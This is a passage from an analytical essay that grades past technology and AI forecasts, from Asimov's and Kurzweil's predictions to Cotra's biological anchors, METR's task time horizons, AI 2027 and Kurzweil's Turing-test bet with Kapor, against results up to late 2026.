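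The table gives the results for predictions made at least thirty years ahead. The third column counts every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong, which gives the lowest possible score on Arb's grades.

| Writer | Right, as a share of clear verdicts | Right, as a share of all | Difficult predictions, clear verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
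| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, which did not happen. Heinlein's correct predictions included one that nobody would travel in time, which raised his score but was not very informative.

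Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on the rest, which is odd if the ratings measure difficulty. With only 21 and 24 cases, chance could explain the difference. The graders also knew what had happened, which makes it hard to judge how surprising a phone with a screen would have seemed in 1964.

The scores also depend on who does the grading. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. Of the ten that matched predictions in Arb's list, the model gave seven the same score as Arb did. It generally graded more harshly than Arb, so a different grader could have lowered the percentages noticeably.

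### Whether the record is "fine"

Karnofsky thinks these results are respectable for people who put little effort into their guesses. He considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor. He notes that hit rates of 40 to 50 per cent recur for interesting predictions, including Kahn and Wiener's, and that a forecaster can be foolishly certain and still be right about half the time on questions where most people would have had no idea. Karnofsky argues that forecasts of advanced AI deserve attention even if they are no better than Asimov's, and he expects them to be better because researchers have put much more work into them.

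Luu graded futurists from a list on Wikipedia and reached the opposite conclusion. He gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, based on the part he read of a 1997 book. Several others made predictions too vague to score. He also thinks Arb's graders were too generous. They gave full marks to a passage that mostly asked questions about computers in sport, and to a statement that a growing problem would become more apparent. He thinks Karnofsky should have counted near misses as misses.

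Counting them that way lowers Asimov's score by nine points and Heinlein's by three, so it explains only a small part of the gap between Arb's scores and Luu's. The rest must come from stricter reading and different forecasters. Luu says that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score significantly higher than the futurists he scored.

Luu also objects to how the 2020 audit of Kurzweil totalled its ratings, 12 per cent of which were "true". Because the graders skipped statements as they pleased, he considers that total meaningless. When he averages the ratings for each statement first, only 3 of the 105 statements round to "true". But only 32, or 30 per cent, round to "false", although half of all ratings were "false", because averaging moves disputed statements towards the middle of the scale. Luu's method therefore shows how rarely the graders agreed that a prediction was true, but it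 doesn't show that Kurzweil was right only 3 per cent of the time.

Luu's account of why futurists fail is more useful than his percentages. Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that phone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead. Alvin Toffler, in his 1970 book *Future Shock*, gave the rising speed of travel as an example of accelerating change, shortly before aircraft stopped getting faster. Luu contrasts such writers with people who knew their subject in detail, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. This comparison favours specialists, because Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead.

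Karnofsky's reading is reasonable if the question is whether thoughtful people can foresee anything about technology thirty years ahead, but Luu's strictness is more appropriate for a claim like Kurzweil's, where the date is central. Most of the Big Three's predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them each author's average lead time. Only 25 predictions from all three writers were technological, difficult and dated, too few to establish how well anyone can date a difficult invention decades ahead. Of these, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were unclear.

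### Early dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI are a closer comparison, and several well-known ones are old enough to judge at least in part.

| Forecaster | Published | What he expected | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Machines often fool judges for five minutes by about 2000 | Estimate of the memory required |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can by 1985 | Success of early programs |
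| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI is largely solved within a generation | Success of early programs |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common by about 2038 | Trend in computing power |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Trend in hardware |

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, both made forecasts that were wrong. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. In 1985 the best programs could still do only narrow jobs, such as working out which parts a computer order needed. Both men had watched programs prove theorems and solve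 puzzles, and they expected the remaining problems to be about as hard. Neither was extrapolating from a measured quantity.

Moravec's forecast is the closest precedent for Kurzweil's, because he also estimated the brain's computing power and extended a trend to reach it. He started from the retina, whose job of detecting edges and motion he could compare with that of computer vision programs. In a 1998 article he estimated that matching it takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, which gives

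10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he used a lower figure of 10¹³ and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Those forecasts imply a 10,000-fold fall in cost in twenty years, or a doubling of computing per dollar every year and a half.

Computing got cheaper faster than Moravec expected. By late 2017, about twelve years before his date, $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10¹³ calculations per second at peak speed, more than his 1988 threshold. The margin is uncertain because an instruction on an ordinary processor can do more than one of these calculations. Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware in 2017, but he had not claimed that it would follow immediately, and 2038 is still to come.

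Turing's forecast was also more accurate about hardware than software. He thought a machine would need about a billion binary digits of memory to pass his test, and an ordinary personal computer had roughly that much in 2000, but no program that year could pass the test as he described it.

Moravec's forecast also supports Kurzweil's less than their similar dates suggest. In 1988 Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain's computing power in 2030, close to Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. But Kurzweil's estimate of that power, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 2,000 times Moravec's figure of 10¹³, a difference of eleven doublings. They arrived at similar years by combining different thresholds with different growth rates and, in Kurzweil's case, extra time for software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching measurements of the same quantity would be.

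Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, always counting from the present, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. These dates make his forecast easier to test than most, though they span 25 years.

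### Ninety-five dates compared

These famous cases are a small selection, and people remember the extreme ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. This rule turns Vinge's range into 2017, 24 years after his forecast, while his phrase "within thirty years" could give any year up to 2023. Small choices like this can move a forecast from one group to another.

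Experts' dates for human-level AI often differed by more than fifty years, so most of them had to be far off, whatever the true date. The dates also clustered about twenty years ahead, with 21 of 62 expert predictions falling 16 to 25 years after the forecast. If the dates had been spread evenly over the next fifty years, only about 12 would have fallen in that window. One popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem important but late enough that nobody will check the forecast during the forecaster's career. The cluster fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since people may simply find twenty years a natural round number. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in thirty years falls outside the cluster.

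Non-experts such as journalists and writers made similar predictions, with 13 of 33 (39 per cent) in that window, compared with 34 per cent for the experts. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that nothing suggests the experts' knowledge helped. With so few predictions, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed a moderate difference. The two groups might also agree because journalists repeat what experts tell them.

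Fifteen predictions of human-level AI had already failed by 2012, and their lead times looked much like those of the other predictions. Forecasters had kept placing human-level AI about the same number of years away as decades passed, as one would expect if the dates came from habit rather than from evidence about the remaining work. The failures don't show that the newer forecasts were wrong too, because every forecast with a date before 2012 had failed, whatever the reasoning behind it.

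Armstrong and Sotala expected forecasts of human-level AI to be poor even before they looked at the data. Research on expertise finds that people judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", which takes many people's steady work, from progress by "insight", which needs a new idea. Moore's Law is the model case of grind, because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a fairly regular rate. Forecasters who use computing power to date human-level AI treat AI progress as grind too. Armstrong and Sotala accept that argument only if the forecaster has shown that no new insights are needed, and they found that forecasters often had not.

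Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. This is the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About the same share would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the fifty years around that point, so the data don't support the law.

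Kurzweil fits the pattern. He turned 51 in 1999, when an American man of that age could expect to live to about 78, and he will be 81 in 2029. He has said he hopes technology will extend his life. This is a reason to check his reasoning carefully, but his forecast could still be right, and his thresholds and growth rates can be tested without knowing his motives.

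## Forecasts of AI progress made from trends since 2020

Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated how much computing power a brain uses and worked out when that much would be cheap. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Muehlhauser and Karnofsky worked, released a more detailed forecast of the same kind, called "biological anchors". She estimated the computation needed to train an AI instead of the power needed to run one, and gave probabilities for a range of years rather than a single date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecast, places her report directly after Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts in its short history of the method.

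Since 2025, forecasters have also been able to extrapolate the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Because this measures what the systems can do, forecasters have to guess less about how computing power turns into ability, but they still have to decide how long a task must be before completing it counts as human-level.

### Biological anchors

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to fit examples. Researchers measure the computation used in this training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described the milestone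 as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. Kurzweil's milestone is about what a machine can do, so the two could happen years apart.

Nobody knew how much computation such a model would need, so Cotra based six estimates on biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains them. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, with the average ancestor treated as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

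The other three anchors assume a network that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does. They differ in how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the network has helped. A second may be enough for a program that predicts the next word, but it could take months for one that runs long projects. Cotra's short range ends at about 17 minutes, her medium range at about 12 days and her long range at about 32 years.

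She then estimated how fast the largest affordable training run would grow after 2025. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and spending to double every 2 years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3 years. Forecasters combine all three into "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how well programs use it. Taking 2.5 years for the algorithms, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

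2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 2.5

The medium anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is about 11.5 powers of ten above GPT-3's training compute. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap takes 11.5 / log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 29 years, which gives 2049. The table shows the same calculation for every anchor, and again for growth of 10.7-fold a year, a later estimate of the actual rate. The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and prices, and the faster growth in spending she expected before 2025.

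| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median FLOP | Year reached at 2.5-fold a year | Year reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short | 15% | 10³² | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2065 | 2037 |

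Cotra kept the last 10 per cent of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was too low. Her full model gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, that the numbers were "very much in flux". One reader replied that the framework assumes very little, because someone who thinks data is the real obstacle can enter a higher training requirement. That makes the framework useful for organising a disagreement, but it also means that the date depends on the values the user enters.

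In August 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She had found that her 2020 figure for computing per dollar was almost ten times too low, but at 2.5-fold annual growth a tenfold error moves the date by only 2.5 years. Her most important reason was a less demanding milestone rather than new data about trends. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could quickly help to build AI that automated the rest of science.

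In her new forecast, the probability of transformative AI also rose by almost 4 percentage points a year before 2040 but only 1 point a year afterwards, a change several readers found too abrupt. Cotra answered that companies could not keep raising their spending so quickly for decades. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s, she expected growth in computation to slow and the probability to rise more slowly as a result.

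Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution and computer training use computation so differently that the amount one used is very weak evidence of the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find better methods before anyone could afford the amounts of computation in the report, and separately thought that its dates were too late. Epoch AI describes Cotra's question as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI. This answers the first objection well, since an upper bound doesn't require AI and brains to work alike. But it also weakens the forecast, because it gives no reason to expect AI near the median date.

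### Which inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander's February 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's inputs with later measurements. He concluded that her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but that her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. She had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the real figure was 3.0, according to Epoch AI's data. By his account, she had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. (His 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, probably because it includes the spending boom she expected before 2025.) Her error on algorithms accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

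Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of six image-recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because researchers could work directly on image scores but not on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Without that adjustment, her figure would have been 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3.0, so most of the error came from the study. Later work found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other input.

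The last column of the table shows how much the dates depend on the growth rate. At 2.5-fold a year, the dates for the six anchors span 32 years, while at 10.7-fold they all fall between 2025 and 2037. Much of the criticism had been about the anchors, especially the one based on worms, but the growth rate had a larger effect on the dates. Kurzweil's date depends on its growth rate in the same way.

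In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, published a successor to her model that included the help AI could give to research. It forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) re-ran the model with newer inputs and got about 2030. Crox reports that the new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, although Alexander presents the whole shift as the effect of correcting them. The rest came from Crox's estimate that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, that lowers the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox supports the estimate with test results and interviews but admits that it is hard to ground in data.

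Alexander also reassessed Yudkowsky's objection. The predicted breakthrough had not come by early 2026, since no new method had displaced large neural networks. The closest candidate was a 2024 technique that lets models compute for longer before they answer, but Alexander didn't think it was big enough to count. He still gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting earlier dates, since either fast progress with existing methods or a new discovery would have been enough to bring them forward.

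Alexander judges Cotra's 2050 median mainly against what forecasters believe now. The median itself can't be checked yet, because transformative AI has not arrived. Her inputs have been tested, and one of them was badly wrong. In an earlier review, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had noticed that she entered the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed values instead of ranges. Using ranges would have given more probability to early dates. Her model put less than 10 per cent on the years before 2030.

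### METR's task time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI ability by how long the same work takes skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used 169 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to many hours, and they timed people on 148 of them. Each AI model usually attempts a task six times. The researchers then fit a curve to its success rates, which can be written as

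P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs, so a model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

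The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the paper's exact figure as 212 days in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. The same paper found a doubling time of 118 days for models released since 2024. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* reported doubling times of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days for the full record.

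On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released the month before, from about 14.5 hours to about 12. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* puts the reduction for recent models at up to 20 per cent. The correction barely affects the trend, because even a 20 per cent cut at the end of a two-year series would lengthen an 89-day doubling time only to about 93 days.

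The shortage of long tasks is a much bigger problem. When METR tested Opus 4.6, only 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four of them every time. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and METR had few that the best models failed. The 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, which equals more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 118 days. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

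### From one hour to one month of work

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. A person works about 167 hours in a month, so a horizon of one work-month is log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings away. The table extends the trend from that model at four rates. The third uses Cotra's doubling time of 3.5 months, which is for progress during 2025 alone.

| Doubling time | When the rate was available | Horizon projected for March 2026 | One work-month reached |
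|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | March 2025 | 3.5 hours | June 2029 |
| 118 days | March 2025 | 10 hours | July 2027 |
| 3.5 months | Early 2026 | 12 hours | April 2027 |
| 89 days | January 2026 | 20 hours | December 2026 |

These rates come from overlapping sets of models, but the forecast dates differ by two and a half years. The trend is unusually smooth, so most of the disagreement comes from how far back each forecaster's data goes.

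METR reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. Going from one hour to 16 in about 55 weeks takes four doublings, or one every 96 days at most. The projection of 3.5 hours, which assumed a doubling every 212 days, was far too low. Measurement noise doesn't explain the error, because even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was above the roughly three hours that a 212-day doubling time gave for February. The 118-day projection was also too low, though less clearly.

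The 89-day doubling time fits the result, but it deserves less credit as a forecast. METR calculated it in January 2026 from models that covered most of the period, so only the last two months tested it. The result of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with either 20 or 40 hours, so it rules out the slow trend but doesn't show whether progress continued at the 89-day rate or went faster. Other 2026 estimates are slightly slower. In May, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

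A forecaster who extends an average over many years assumes that the underlying rate never changed. Farmer and Lafond's formula makes the same assumption, so in it a longer record always improves the estimate. When the rate does change, as this one seems to have done around 2024, the older data make the forecast worse. But a single year of data contains only a few doublings and a handful of record-setting models, so a forecaster can easily mistake a lucky run for a new trend.

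Cotra later explained that she had relied too heavily on the older, slower trend in her own forecast for 2026. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. She forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. She started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. The 118-day doubling time would have given 43 hours, and the rate for 2025 alone would have given 54. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called her median much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's current tasks can't confirm a horizon that long, so it may never be possible to score this forecast properly.

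### Forecasts graded so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known recent forecast with dates close enough to check. It describes month by month how AI might speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, later graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take 35 months and happen around March 2028.

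The group's later forecasts have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. By this he means AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its update for early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that he had moved the date to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new tests and results from newer models. His median moved by more than a year in about three months, so a quoted figure is hard to interpret without the date he gave it.

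In January 2026 Cotra also named five concrete tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20 per cent chance. She scored these predictions in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | Task given 80% | By 13 August | Task given 20% | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
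| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not done |
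| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities don't clearly support this. They imply 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 successes by the end of December. About 60 per cent of the forecast period had passed by 13 August, so an even rate would have produced three successes by then. She counted three, plus the doubtful mathematics paper. Her forecasts therefore look well calibrated, though ten related tasks are weak evidence. The evidence for faster progress comes almost entirely from mathematics, where AI systems had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures within a few months.

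Earlier forecasts of test scores were too low. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid skilled forecasters to predict results for June 2022. They expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on MATH, the set of competition problems that also appeared in the 2022 persuasion tournament. It scored 50 per cent. Cotra cited surprises like this when she moved her forecast dates earlier. One of her readers replied that the gain came from combining fairly simple techniques with a huge amount of computation. If he was right, a forecaster who tracked spending on computation might have predicted the gain better than one who tracked past scores.

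Experts have also expected some abilities too early. The Asterisk magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly* graded 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The researchers had expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022 and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. The article judged that neither had happened by publication, though it called the grading hard and subjective.

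These forecasts have erred in both directions. Forecasters who extended a steady trend in scores, horizons or algorithms mostly underestimated progress. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate and was too early, as Kurzweil was when he assumed an accelerating curve for hardware. Cotra underestimated revenue. She expected the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, and by her account it reached about $30.5 billion. But nearly all of these forecasts cover the same few years of rapid growth, when any cautious forecast was likely to be too low, so they are weak evidence about what would happen in a slower period.

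### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable results, unlike much real work. Cotra similarly says that she chose ten tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also unusually easy for AI. She thought AI systems still lacked the reliability and judgement to plan a wedding, which involves negotiating with caterers and photographers for months and noticing when something has gone wrong. Some readers doubted that AI could explain its mathematical results well enough to write a publishable paper, although it had found the proofs.

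The horizon can also understate what AI can do. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how AI agents (programs that work through many steps by themselves) wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). This work would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. The results were imperfect, and the agents seem to have managed the work mostly because their instructions were extremely precise.

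The time horizon is also harder to interpret for long tasks. A test of 10,000 simple arithmetic problems takes a person about 83 hours, but it is 10,000 separate tasks of thirty seconds each. METR avoids tasks that divide this easily, which is simple for hour-long work such as finding a single error in a program. It is harder for a month-long software project, which a team would normally split into parts. If AI can also split up projects, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size.

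Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. Two months of work is about 333 hours, which is about two doublings more than 80 hours, or eight months later at 118 days per doubling. A forecast of when software work will be automated therefore depends less on this choice of threshold than on whether the measured tasks resemble that work.

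Direct measurements of AI's effect on work are rarer. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in software they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The leading models at the time had horizons of about an hour or two, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But it is a strong reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. A reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out that most later figures are estimates of this kind, and that Anthropic's staff had reported gains from Opus 4.6 ranging from 30 to 700 per cent.

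## The 2029 date measured against AI in late 2026

As of November 2026, Kurzweil's date is about three years away, and AI is advanced enough to compare with each milestone he has tied to that date. Programs pass short Turing tests, but his bet on a much longer one is still open. AI systems do many of the tasks that educated people do, though not yet all of them. Nobody is close to re-creating a scanned human brain.

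### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the terms of the bet. Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member they agree on form a committee, which picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges text messages for two hours with each of the four candidates (the computer and the three foils), so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent life stories. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions.

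- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

A computer that nobody could tell from a person could still fail the ranking in a trial. With one judge, it would reach the top two places only half the time, by chance. Taking the median of three judges improves its odds somewhat, because ties count in its favour. Each session has at least three trials, and the rules do not specify how many the computer must win. If it has an even chance in each trial, it has an 87.5 per cent chance of winning at least one of three and a 12.5 per cent chance of winning all three. The committee sets the detailed procedure, so its decision on how many wins are required could settle the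 bet.

### Turing tests so far

The best-known result is from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 284 people and analysed 1,023 games. In each game an interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games when it was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang and rarely wrote more than a few words. They chose it in 36 per cent when it was told only to seem human, and they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

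Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 more often than the half expected from guessing, so they found it more convincing than the real people. ELIZA's low score shows that they could usually spot a weak program. But a typical game had only eight messages, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in just 12 per cent of games. The result is therefore strong evidence about small talk but little evidence about intellectual work. Interrogators did best when they wrote something bizarre or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot abandon its instructions. Few used these tactics, but a judge with two hours could try many of them. Jones and Bergen left longer tests and expert judges to future research.

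Later tests have been small. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which everyone was both judge and respondent and participants sometimes mistook models for people. These results fit the prediction in Kurzweil's 1999 book that passes under loose conditions would be reported frequently by 2019, though they came a few years late.

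Kurzweil has never accepted short tests as proof. When the makers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman claimed in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test, he published a transcript to show its weaknesses, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he didn't think fifteen minutes was enough. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and a 70 per cent rate of correct identification were his prediction for about the year 2000, not part of the test.

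*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to expect a longer test to be harder. In its experiment, more than 3,800 people read pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one answer written by a person and one by an AI model, and had to say which was which. The researchers scored them by sensitivity (d′), on which guessing scores zero. People asked to pick the human answer over one by GPT-5 scored only 0.27, which means they were right less than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5 scored about 2 as a judge and was right more than 80 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model identified over 90 per cent of the answers from features such as punctuation and typing errors, so the answers did differ in ways that most people missed.

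A judge who sees more answers can add up weak clues. If the clues are independent and the judge combines them perfectly, sensitivity after n answers is

d′(n) = d′(1) × √n

Starting from a sensitivity of 0.27, a judge would need about 55 answers to reach 2, which a two-hour chat has room for. Real judges would do worse, because the same clue often repeats and people forget what they read an hour ago. A team preparing a program for the bet could also train it to make more typing errors. The judges can't use GPT-5 to help them, since Kurzweil's rules exclude anyone who uses machine intelligence to enhance their own.

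In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' question about this bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), together gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. That seems reasonable given how quickly programs have improved at short conversations, but the result also depends on the committee organising a fair final session in 2029.

### Any cognitive task an educated human can do

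No list of successes could fully confirm that AI can do any cognitive task, though one lasting failure would refute it. A practical test would draw tasks at random from the work that educated people do. If a machine completed n of them without failing, we could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below about 3/n, so 300 successes in a row would put the rate below 1 per cent. Existing benchmarks aren't random samples, since their designers choose tasks that are easy to score.

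Some of the strongest evidence in Kurzweil's favour comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player must work out the rules without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. That September, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

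The scores differ because the foundation used two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The lower score comes from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, so it is the fair one to compare with 0.5 per cent. The higher score comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing a long history of moves. That score is arguably more relevant to Kurzweil's definition, which concerns what AI can do and does not restrict the surrounding software. But the foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and learning a small game is much easier than learning a job.

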